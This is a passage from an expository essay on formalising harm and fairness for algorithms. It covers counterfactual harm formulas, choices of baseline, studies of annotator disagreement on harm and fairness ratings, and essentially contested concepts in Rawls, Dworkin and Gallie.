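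A study of bail in Kentucky, which he cites, supports the point. After the state introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. Judges had become more lenient in response to the scores, but those in mostly white rural counties did so more than those in more racially mixed urban areas. The researchers did not find that the scores were more biased than the judges had been. A table of the scoring tool's false positives would not have shown this difference in how judges responded.

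A program can also pass every comparison between groups and still be objectionable. Narayanan asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. It would still have helped to lock people up for crimes they had not committed, which some philosophers of law think is wrong whoever the people are. He also describes a hiring tool that scored applicants from videos and gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool could be equally arbitrary towards everyone. Vendors of such software advertise that it has passed audits for bias, but as far as Narayanan knows, they have never let independent auditors check whether it works.

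The charge is strongest against people who think that choosing the right formula would make a court or an employer fair. It is weaker against Hedden, who agrees that a fair prediction can feed into an unjust decision and that the remedy may be to change the decision or the society around it. He and Narayanan differ over whether a prediction can itself be fair or unfair. Hedden's example of a score that means one thing for men and another for women suggests that it can. Narayanan doesn't dismiss the measures, and he regards equal error rates as a meaningful one. In an earlier book with Barocas and Hardt, he called the measures "at best diagnostics", which is close to Fleisher's view.

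Narayanan does deny that scholars should have the last word on which gaps are acceptable. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. An investigation found that the share of white residents living in those areas was more than double the share of black residents. How far a shop should go to make up for centuries of segregation is a hard question, and Narayanan remarks that one could write a definition of fairness to support almost any answer. He thinks the public should settle the question through democratic politics. On this view, even a philosopher who had found the correct measure would have to persuade the people who would live under it.

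## How do definitions of harm differ once they are written as formulas?

A definition of harm usually compares a person's situation with some other situation, and the main definitions differ over what that other situation is. Suppose a woman wins the lottery and a thief takes half the money. If harm means ending up in a bad state, the thief hasn't harmed her, because she is still rich. If harm means leaving someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, he has harmed her, because without the theft she would have the whole jackpot. If harm means causing someone to fall below a default level of wellbeing, the verdict depends on whether the default is based on an ordinary income or the full prize.

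The bad-outcome definition is the easiest to compute, because a program only has to count deaths, injuries or losses. It can miss harm to people like the lottery winner, who lose a lot but are still well off. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* therefore counts both ill-being and a loss of wellbeing over time as harm. On this account, the theft is a harm because the winner had more money before it than after.

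### Two formulas

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. Let a be an action and ā a default action to compare it with, such as giving a patient no treatment. U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected. If utility depends only on the outcome, the expected harm of a is

E[harm of a] = Σ P(Y_a = y, Y_ā = y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

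The sum runs over every pair of outcomes, where y is what would follow the action and y* is what would follow the default. Each pair adds the loss in going from y* to y, multiplied by the probability that both outcomes hold for the same person. The "max" turns gains into zeros, so one patient's recovery can't cancel another's injury. If the only outcomes are survival, worth 1, and death, worth 0, the formula reduces to the probability that a patient dies after the action but would have survived under the default.

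Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. For them, an action harms someone if the actual outcome is worse than d and taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. They test for causation by changing the action and checking whether the outcome changes, but they may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something worse when no other facts are held fixed.

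They added a measure of the amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). If o is the actual outcome and o′ is the outcome under an alternative, the harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

for whichever alternative makes this largest. Suppose a diner with a $100 bill leaves a tip of $1, where $20 is customary and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter. If she had $30 with her, the harm is 0.20 − 0.01, or 0.19, because the waiter had no claim to more than the customary tip. If she had only $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04, because she couldn't have left more than that.

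### Two treatments with the same death rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their formula with a disease that half of patients survive without treatment. Treatment one cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment two cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 20 percent of patients die, so outcomes alone give no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment one.

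To calculate the harm, they give patients three independent traits. Half are robust and would survive untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment one, and 20 percent have a fatal allergy to treatment two. Among 1,000 patients, the definitions then give these counts:

| | Treatment one | Treatment two |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 200 | 200 |
| Patients who die but would have survived untreated | 0 | 100 |
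| Patients whom the drug itself kills | 0 | 200 |
| Patients harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 160 | 200 |

Treatment one never kills a robust patient, meaning one who would survive the disease untreated, so its counterfactual harm is zero. Treatment two kills 200 of 1,000 patients, all of them allergic, but 100 of those would have died of the disease anyway, so its counterfactual harm is 10 percent. Someone who thinks the doctor harms every patient the drug kills, including those 100, would put the harm at 20 percent.

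The last row differs because Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and take being cured as the default. Of the 200 patients who die after treatment one, 160 would have survived treatment two, so the choice of treatment one caused those 160 deaths. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did. Richens and colleagues object that people would normally call treatment one less effective for those 160 patients rather than harmful.

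The 10 percent figure also assumes that the allergy is independent of robustness. If every allergic patient would have died untreated, treatment two's counterfactual harm is zero, and if every one would have survived, it is 20 percent. Researchers could not distinguish these cases using only a trial's death rates, because they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. So two people can agree on the formula, the baseline and the trial results, and still disagree about the harm because they disagree about whether the allergic patients would have survived untreated.

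### When someone else would have done it anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the simple counterfactual formula gives a harm of zero, which is hard to accept. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption. Pre-emption also explains why the table's counts for treatment two differ, since the drug kills 100 patients who would otherwise have died of the disease.

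Beckers and colleagues solve the problem by holding fixed that Eve did not steal the clubs. If Alice hadn't stolen them either, Bob would still have them, so her theft caused his loss. Richens and colleagues get the same verdict by calculating only the direct harm of Alice's action, leaving out its effect on Eve. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) proposes a more mechanical test for causation in general. The test replaces the cause with an action that does nothing and checks whether a backup cause takes over. If one does, the test replaces that too, and continues until no backup is left. Here it would remove Alice's theft and then Eve's.

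Deciding whether someone should get credit for preventing another person's harmful act takes a value judgment as well as causal facts, as two cases from Richens and colleagues show. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have the same causal equations, yet they think that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not, in the sense that matters morally, by shooting him. They therefore use the direct harm for the robbery and the total harm, which includes Alice's effect on Eve, for the shooting. They point out that Alice fired to prevent the torture. Her motive is also a fact, but the equations don't include it, and treating it as morally relevant is a value judgment.

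Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which causal paths to count gives modellers too much freedom to get the answer they want. Their own definition gives modellers too little freedom, as an example from Richens and colleagues shows. A soldier is drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

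### Harming and failing to benefit

Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs, then keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so a counterfactual definition that compares this outcome with the one where Batman gives them away counts his decision as harm. Most people would say Batman only failed to benefit Robin.

Here people can agree on the causal facts and still disagree about whether Robin was harmed, because that depends on what he was entitled to. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at having no clubs, so Robin is not harmed. They would set it higher if he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season. Similarly, they hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and nearly always gets them, but not a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Anyone could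 look up how often customers tip, but deciding whether the custom gives the waiter a claim on the money takes a value judgment.

Richens and colleagues put the same judgment into the default action. By default, a friend doesn't hand over golf clubs, but a shop assistant does if the customer has already paid. A default action concerns what the agent would do, whereas a default utility concerns how well off the other person should be, so the two can lead to different judgments about who caused harm. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs and Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Beckers and colleagues' definition counts the robbery as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice could also have prevented that outcome by giving Bob a club, so by the same definition she harmed him too. With a default action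 for each person, Eve harmed Bob and Alice did not.

Definitions that compare an action with a default can also go wrong. A doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues argue that if the default is to follow the guidelines, such a definition implies that the doctor caused no harm, which seems false. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do. Here they would compare the medicine with no treatment.

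De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that pre-emption and failure to benefit both cause problems for the counterfactual account because people judge these cases using unstated ideas about wellbeing that the account leaves out. If that is right, the account only appears neutral about what makes a life go well, and the same is true of a formula based on it.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline, or default utility, can reverse which option counts as more harmful. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a medicine keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or causes death (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 2 percent. If the default is full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.02, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the medicine for years and the default is 0.5,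 the medicine does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.01, so surgery is more harmful. The two calculations differ only in what they assume the patient may reasonably expect.

Beckers and colleagues think that "no treatment" is a bad default for the two-treatment example, because a doctor who treats nobody would then count as harming nobody, even though half of the patients die. But Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit, by subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the expected utility. Compared with no treatment, treatment two saves 400 of the 1,000 patients and kills 100 who would have lived. The doctor should therefore still prefer treatment two to no treatment, unless a death that it causes counts for more than four times as much as a death that it prevents (λ above 3). The objection is much stronger against a machine told only to avoid harm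 than against one that also counts benefits.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the stationary car, and the second would have injured Bob more badly. Given only those options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims he would then have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. A driving simulator might help to answer the causal question of whether he could have reacted in time, but whether the manufacturer should have let drivers try is not a causal question. Beckers and colleagues say that their analysis shows where the two sides disagree but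 does not settle the matter, and that reasonable people can disagree about defaults.

Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), accepts that the right comparison varies with context, as it does for other statements about what would have happened. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, proposes that each situation raises a question about what is good for the person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to that question. Norcross goes further, holding that at the most basic level there are no facts about which acts harm people. *Some Acts Really Harm* rejects this conclusion and defends the standard account against his criticisms.

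If Klocksiem is right, two mappings with different baselines may not conflict. A regulator who asks whether a drug is worse than a placebo and a family that asks whether the hospital chose the wrong drug can get different answers that are both correct. The mappings do conflict when a court has to decide whether to compensate the family, because the court must pick one comparison.

### Counting harm for more than benefit

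Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Shiffrin (2012) argues more generally in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* that avoiding harm seems to matter more than providing a comparable benefit, and often more than a greater one. A weight such as λ builds this priority into a machine's decisions, which can make a practical difference. Using trial data on aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective patients, Richens and colleagues calculated that a dose below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

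Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, found that giving more weight to a death a choice causes than to one it prevents can lead to absurd advice. Suppose you must play Russian roulette, and may switch from a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns' results are independent, switching has a 6 in 42 chance of saving you and a 5 in 42 chance of killing you when the first gun would not have. If being killed by the switch counts twice as much as being saved by it, you should keep the deadlier gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating the result of each shot as pure chance and comparing the overall probabilities of survival before applying the weight.

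They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail for 1/6 and 1/7 of patients, each because of a different genetic condition. The numbers are the same, but switching antidotes would now kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate. Causal facts determine whether a risk comes from chance or from a fixed trait of the patient, but whether that difference should matter depends on the reason for the extra weight.

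Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the weighting by applying the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can release a defendant or demand cash bail, which slightly lowers the overall chance of a new arrest. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14 percent of defendants but cause one for 12 percent. A judge who especially wants to avoid harm done by the state could sensibly choose release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they take into account what would have happened under each option, not only what did happen. The proof answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show which weight is right. They note that different decision-makers may use different utilities for ethical reasons, even in the same setting.

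A related objection concerns choices among three or more options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe an invented trial of treatments for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
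| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who compares the options in pairs by counting how many patients each would harm could therefore choose strong antibiotics over nothing, weak over strong, and nothing over weak. This is partly because the rule counts a small loss the same as a large one. For this reason, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines two quantities, the share of people who do worse under an action and the size of their expected loss. Koch and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that change with the available options, and show that a ranking with a fixed context never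 produces such a cycle.

Sawant and Stensrud would call a treatment harmful if its average utility is lower than the standard treatment's. A trial can measure this directly, so the definition avoids comparing what happens to a patient with what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. But someone still has to assign the utilities, and people can disagree about those values. Sawant and Stensrud show that one set of utilities ranks strong antibiotics best and no treatment worst, while another reverses that ranking, even though both sets put the outcomes in the same order from best to worst.

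Some AI developers do without a formula. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists considerations for the model to weigh against the benefits, such as how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether Claude is its proximate cause. *SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate computers, counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is done for. Such a test needs no explicit default, but its results depend on who the careful reader is.

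## How much do people differ in what they call harmful or fair?

Careful readers disagree about harm, and several research groups have recently measured how much by showing the same items to many annotators (people who rate or label examples) and comparing their answers. The most detailed of these studies is about requests someone might send to a chatbot.

### A hundred people and 150 requests

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests. Each person imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. The instructions gave two examples: a question about the weather in Seattle for 0, and a question about trafficking children across borders for 100. For everything in between, people had to use their own values and judgment.

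The researchers wanted requests that would divide people. They took 5,692 existing prompts and had a language model write eleven versions on the topic of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. They then used a search program to pick 150 of these 62,612 versions, with a target of 84 percent from the middle of the range and 2 percent from the two extremes. One of the requests that divided people most was to name the objects that the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

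People did agree about clear cases. As a check, the researchers added three plainly harmful requests, which averaged 92, and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 6.6.

Li and colleagues then examined what could explain the variance of the ratings, or how widely they spread. Features of the request, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3 percent. Traits of the annotators, such as age, education, politics, empathy and moral outlook, explained 2.3 percent, rising to 6.9 percent when the model also included combinations of traits, such as political views together with experience of abuse online. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

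The small figures for traits mean that the traits in the questionnaire predict little, not that people hardly differ. Two people of the same age, education, politics and moral outlook can still rate a request 30 points apart, and that gap counts as unexplained. A model with request features, traits and combinations of the two explained only about 30 percent of the variance. Some of the unexplained variance may arise because the list of features describes the requests crudely. But when the researchers replaced the list with a much richer numerical description, taken from inside a language model, the explained share rose only to 39 percent. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between people in their convictions, their reading of the request or their attention during a task that typically took over an hour.

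The percentages also depend on which requests the researchers chose. If half had been about the weather and half about trafficking children, differences between requests would have explained nearly all of the variance in ratings. So the figure of 27.3 percent applies to these borderline requests, as rated by 100 Americans, and not to judgments of harm in general.

Predicting one person's ratings gives better evidence that the differences are more than noise. The researchers gave language models 100 of a person's ratings as examples and had them predict the same person's ratings of the other 50 requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was off by 0.196 on average, compared with 0.254 when the examples were the group's average ratings, 0.263 with no examples, and 0.386 for random guesses. If people departed from the average only at random, their own ratings would not have helped more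 than the group's, so the departures follow a pattern.

The pattern need not be moral, since someone who rates everything high is also easier to predict from their own ratings. When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of the person's apparent values instead of the ratings, its error fell only to 0.233, less than half the improvement that the ratings gave. Li and colleagues suggest that such summaries miss some of what drives people's judgments. Another possible reason is that they leave out how the person uses the scale. Even the best predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100.

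### Pictures, groups and countries

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied 1,000 pictures made by image generators, each shown with its prompt. They too favoured items that earlier raters had disagreed about. Their 637 raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, each defined by gender, generation and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Agreement on the five-point scale was low, at 0.24, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

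The differences between groups were small by comparison, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. These figures are for how harmful people themselves found a picture. When they judged how harmful others would find it, they gave higher ratings and the gaps between groups narrowed.

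Small average gaps can still change whether a borderline picture is judged safe or unsafe. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared each ethnic group with everyone else. Among the 450 pictures that involved bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6 percent, that the other panels would probably have passed.

The raters in both studies lived in the United States or Britain. For a wider comparison, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their countries, and found only eight among 1,062 candidates. They sorted countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for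 age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. On average, though, accounting for zone reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5 percent.

They also divided countries into four broad groups, by whether people lean towards traditional or secular values and whether they value survival or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if most people in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. About 10 percent of items met this test, and about 3 percent did when the researchers required stronger evidence. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries marked a comment attacking the Catholic Church as offensive, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. With so few raters per group, some of these differences will be due to chance.

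The amount of disagreement in a dataset also depends on whom the researchers ask. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, used only British raters, about 90 percent of them white, because people with opposed cultural assumptions would have given polarised ratings. The paper describes these ratings as one of several possible reference points. Disagreement also depends on which items people are asked about. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with the company's rules for how its models should behave. This doesn't contradict the wide disagreement over chatbot requests and pictures, because the researchers in those studies looked for cases that divide people.

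### Which measure of fairness do people prefer?

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested whether ordinary people judge fairness by any of the statistical measures over which ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed. The researchers showed 100 people imaginary defendants, ten at a time. Participants saw each defendant's race and gender, whether the defendant had reoffended, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted, then chose the more discriminatory algorithm. After at most 20 choices, a program worked out which of four measures best matched the person's answers.

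For predictions of crime, demographic parity, which means flagging an equal share of each group, matched the judgments of 80 percent of participants. Equal predictive value, Northpointe's measure, matched 2 percent, equal false negative rates, one of ProPublica's measures, matched 4 percent, and equal accuracy matched none. Among another 100 people, who judged predictions of skin cancer, demographic parity matched 73 percent. The researchers had expected error rates to matter most for crime and equal accuracy to matter most for cancer. For crime, participants instead favoured demographic parity, which Chouldechova finds hard to justify in that setting.

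Participants may have favored demographic parity because it is the easiest measure to see. They only have to count the predictions for each group and can ignore who actually reoffended. One person explained that the algorithm had expected only black women to reoffend. To test this, the researchers tried a version that calculated all four measures for the participants. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. Asking which algorithm is more discriminatory may also have led people to compare totals for each group.

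In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), Saxena, Huang and colleagues told 200 people that a loan officer had $50,000 to divide between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70 and 40 percent, the proportional split gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. People rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs of rates, and fairer than giving everything to the better applicant for the two pairs with the closest rates.

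Saxena and colleagues call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", but it has little to do with the calibration of risk scores. It may appeal to people partly because it is a compromise between the other two options. In a second experiment, 1,800 people also learned the applicants' race. When the applicants' repayment rates were 70 and 40 percent, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. The researchers see this as support for affirmative action. The judgment doesn't fit any of the three definitions they tested, because all three treat race as irrelevant.

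Later studies have not found one fairness measure that people consistently prefer. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) surveyed people about a model for organ transplants. Of three measures, they gave demographic parity the least weight for gender, race and age. For race, its weight was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for a measure based on error rates and 0.42 for one similar to equal predictive value. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted people into five clusters by which measures they cared about in a job-matching system. Disparate impact, which is closely related to demographic parity, tended to come first in only one cluster, and two clusters had no particular preference among the fairness measures.

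One person may also favor more than one measure of fairness. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) had 26 people without AI expertise audit a credit-rating system. The participants decided which features to protect, which fairness measure to use for each and how large a gap to allow. They chose different measures for different features, wanted to protect far more features than the law covers, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own measure. An experiment that matches each person with one measure from a short list would miss most of this.

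Popular support can also come from confusion. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) tested how well people understood three fairness measures and found that those who understood a measure less also tended to object to it less.

### Five reasons for a disagreement

Suppose one annotator rates the request about self-harm 20 and another rates it 80. They may have different values, but at least four other explanations are possible, and more than one can apply at once.

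When two people rate the same request differently, one of them may have been careless. Li and colleagues checked for this by hiding three items among the requests, each telling people to give a rating within a certain range, and they excluded the eight of their 108 recruits who failed. This catches people who aren't reading, but not someone whose attention slips for a moment. A better test is to ask the same people about some of the same requests a few weeks later, since they are unlikely to repeat careless answers. Carelessness usually explains only some of the disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. They disagreed about more than 30 percent of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

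Annotators may also disagree because the case is unclear. The request doesn't say who is asking, so one annotator may picture a nursing student and the other a teenager in danger. They might agree if they pictured the same person. Researchers can test this by adding the missing details and checking whether the ratings move closer together. They can also let people say they are unsure, as Rastogi and colleagues did, although groups may use this option differently. In *D3CODE* (2024), a cross-cultural dataset on offensive language, people aged 50 and over were more likely to choose "I don't understand", as were people from North America, Western Europe and Oceania. Some of these differences may reflect how willing people are to admit confusion.

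The two annotators may instead disagree about the facts. One might think the information is harmless because any library has it, while the other thinks a list could push someone in crisis towards acting. Researchers can ask annotators separately how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, then give everyone the same evidence and ask again. If the annotators then agree, their disagreement was about facts. Factual beliefs also affect judgments of fairness. The 85 participants in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), who were mostly young and well educated, did not equate fairness with equal results for each group, and their judgments depended on what they thought had caused the differences. Friedler and colleagues described the same choice of assumptions for college admissions.

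People can also use the scale differently. Take three invented annotators:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Cleo | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Ana and Ben are 30 points apart on every request but agree on which is worst. Ana and Cleo are closer on average, at about 27 points, but rank the requests in opposite orders. An average error or a correlation alone would give a misleading picture of one of these pairs. Researchers can separate the two patterns by asking people to compare requests directly, or by splitting each rating into parts:

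rating = overall average + effect of the request + strictness of the rater + this rater's particular reaction to this request + chance

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a split of this kind and finds stable differences in how strict people are and in how they interpret particular items. Its case study was about language rather than morality, so a stable difference between raters isn't necessarily a difference in moral values. Researchers also can't separate the last two parts of the sum unless people rate the same request more than once.

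In the statistical model that Saakyan and colleagues used, a rater's cultural zone can only shift all of that person's ratings up or down together, so the 5 percent reduction reflects differences in strictness. Strictness could also explain some of the culturally sensitive items, because a group that rates everything slightly higher will flag items that fall just below the line elsewhere. But if the groups had differed only in strictness, only the strictest one should have flagged many items that no other group did. In the largest dataset, raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries were alone in flagging 289 items, and raters from secular, self-expressive countries were alone in flagging 126 others. Unless chance produced much of this pattern, the groups disagreed about which comments were offensive as well as about how offensive comments are in general.

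Even a constant gap like the one between Ana and Ben may reflect a real disagreement, since Ben may think that AI systems should be more cautious. A researcher could ask both of them whether the assistant should answer each request. If they give the same answers, the 30-point gap probably reflects only a difference in how they use the scale.

The remaining explanation is that people hold different values, and this needs positive evidence as well as the elimination of other explanations. A difference in values should persist after people have the same context and facts, and it should fit what they say about their values elsewhere. Li and colleagues found some links of this kind. People who leaned towards authority and power, and away from concern for everyone's welfare, gave more weight to sexual content in judging harm, though the effect was only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.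 Asking people for their reasons also helps, because they can agree on a rating and still disagree about values, as the interviews about kidney allocation showed.

Li and colleagues screened out inattentive raters and measured participants' values, but they did not repeat the requests, add context or supply facts. So we can't tell from their ratings how much of the disagreement was moral.

### Why disagreement does not make both sides right

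If a study did all of this and found two people who still disagreed because of their values, that would be good evidence that both of their mappings of harm are reasonable, but not that both are correct. One of the culturally sensitive items was a post congratulating Uganda on "fighting back" against homosexuality. Among raters from secular, self-expressive countries, 11 of 15 marked it as harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries. Neither group's ratings establish whether the post is harmful. Philosophers disagree about whether lasting moral disagreement is evidence against a single right answer, and counting raters can't settle that question.

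Agreement about what is fair doesn't prove that the shared view is right. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate measure of fairness is the one that best reflects people's own idea of fairness in the setting. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this kind of research assumes people are good judges of fairness and then treats their opinions as the correct answers. Suppose 80 percent of the public really did favour demographic parity in court. That would be a reason to think they would accept a tool that satisfied it, which matters for whether a court may legitimately use one. But a defendant who got a longer sentence to make the totals match across groups could still ask whether the 80 percent were right.

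## Can people share a moral concept and still apply it to different things?

When two people map "fair" to data in different ways, they may share a concept of fairness and disagree about how to apply it, or they may mean different things by the word. If they mean different things, both mappings can easily be correct, because each belongs to a different concept. Pluralism about mappings is the view that different mappings of a single concept can all be acceptable, so the case is relevant to it only if the two people share a concept.

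In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) describe two people who use the same word with different meanings. Kano, a visitor from another world, seems to tell Sonya that it is fine to torture puppies for fun. She argues with him until she learns that "torture" means "play with" in his language, and then they have nothing left to argue about. ProPublica and Northpointe, by contrast, could each see exactly what the other had measured, and they still disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair. This suggests that they were talking about the same thing, but it doesn't prove it, because people can argue for years without noticing that they mean different things.

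### One concept, several conceptions

The political philosopher John Rawls explained such disputes by distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. People who share the concept agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can still disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and so hold different conceptions.

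The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated the same distinction with a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. He would also admit that one of his examples was mistaken if a child convinced him. So he wants them to follow the concept of fairness rather than his own conception of it. If he had told them to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a conception.

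A manager who tells engineers to make a hiring tool fair is like the father. The engineers have to form a conception of fairness before they can write any code, and they can get it wrong. If the manager instead tells them to equalise false positive rates, the manager has already chosen the conception.

Almost anyone would agree with Rawls that institutions should avoid "arbitrary" distinctions, but people might still mean quite different things by "arbitrary".

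### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to distinguish genuine long disputes from confusions. He explained his answer with an invented sport, similar to skittles, in which teams bowl at objects. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. The game has no points, judges or seasons. "The champions" are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters call their own team the champions and try to persuade everyone else to agree.

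Gallie argues that supporters of the fast bowlers and supporters of the straight bowlers have a reason to quarrel, though someone could object that the two teams are just doing different things well. He says that all the teams developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or a tradition of teams, and that they all accept its way of playing as the way to play the game. The exemplar's play combined speed, direction and spin, and different admirers valued different parts of it most, so they are arguing about how to carry on the same way of playing.

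Gallie gives seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The concept appraises something, by crediting it as a valuable achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the importance of the parts in different orders without absurdity.
4. The achievement is "open", meaning that it changes with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
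5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar.
7. It is plausible that their competition keeps up or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added two more, the exemplar and the benefits of competition, to distinguish such concepts from confused ones.

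Fairness in courts meets the first five conditions reasonably well. Its exemplar is less obvious, but Gallie applied this condition loosely to real cases. For democracy, he accepted a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution. The tradition of equality before the law might serve just as well for fairness. Competition over the concept has had benefits, since the COMPAS dispute led researchers to define their measures more carefully. But Gallie warned that a contest can do more harm than good, for example if it divides people into hostile political camps.

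Harm doesn't fit the first condition as he worded it, because nobody thinks of harm as an achievement. Later writers such as Michael Freeden extended the idea to things people disapprove of.

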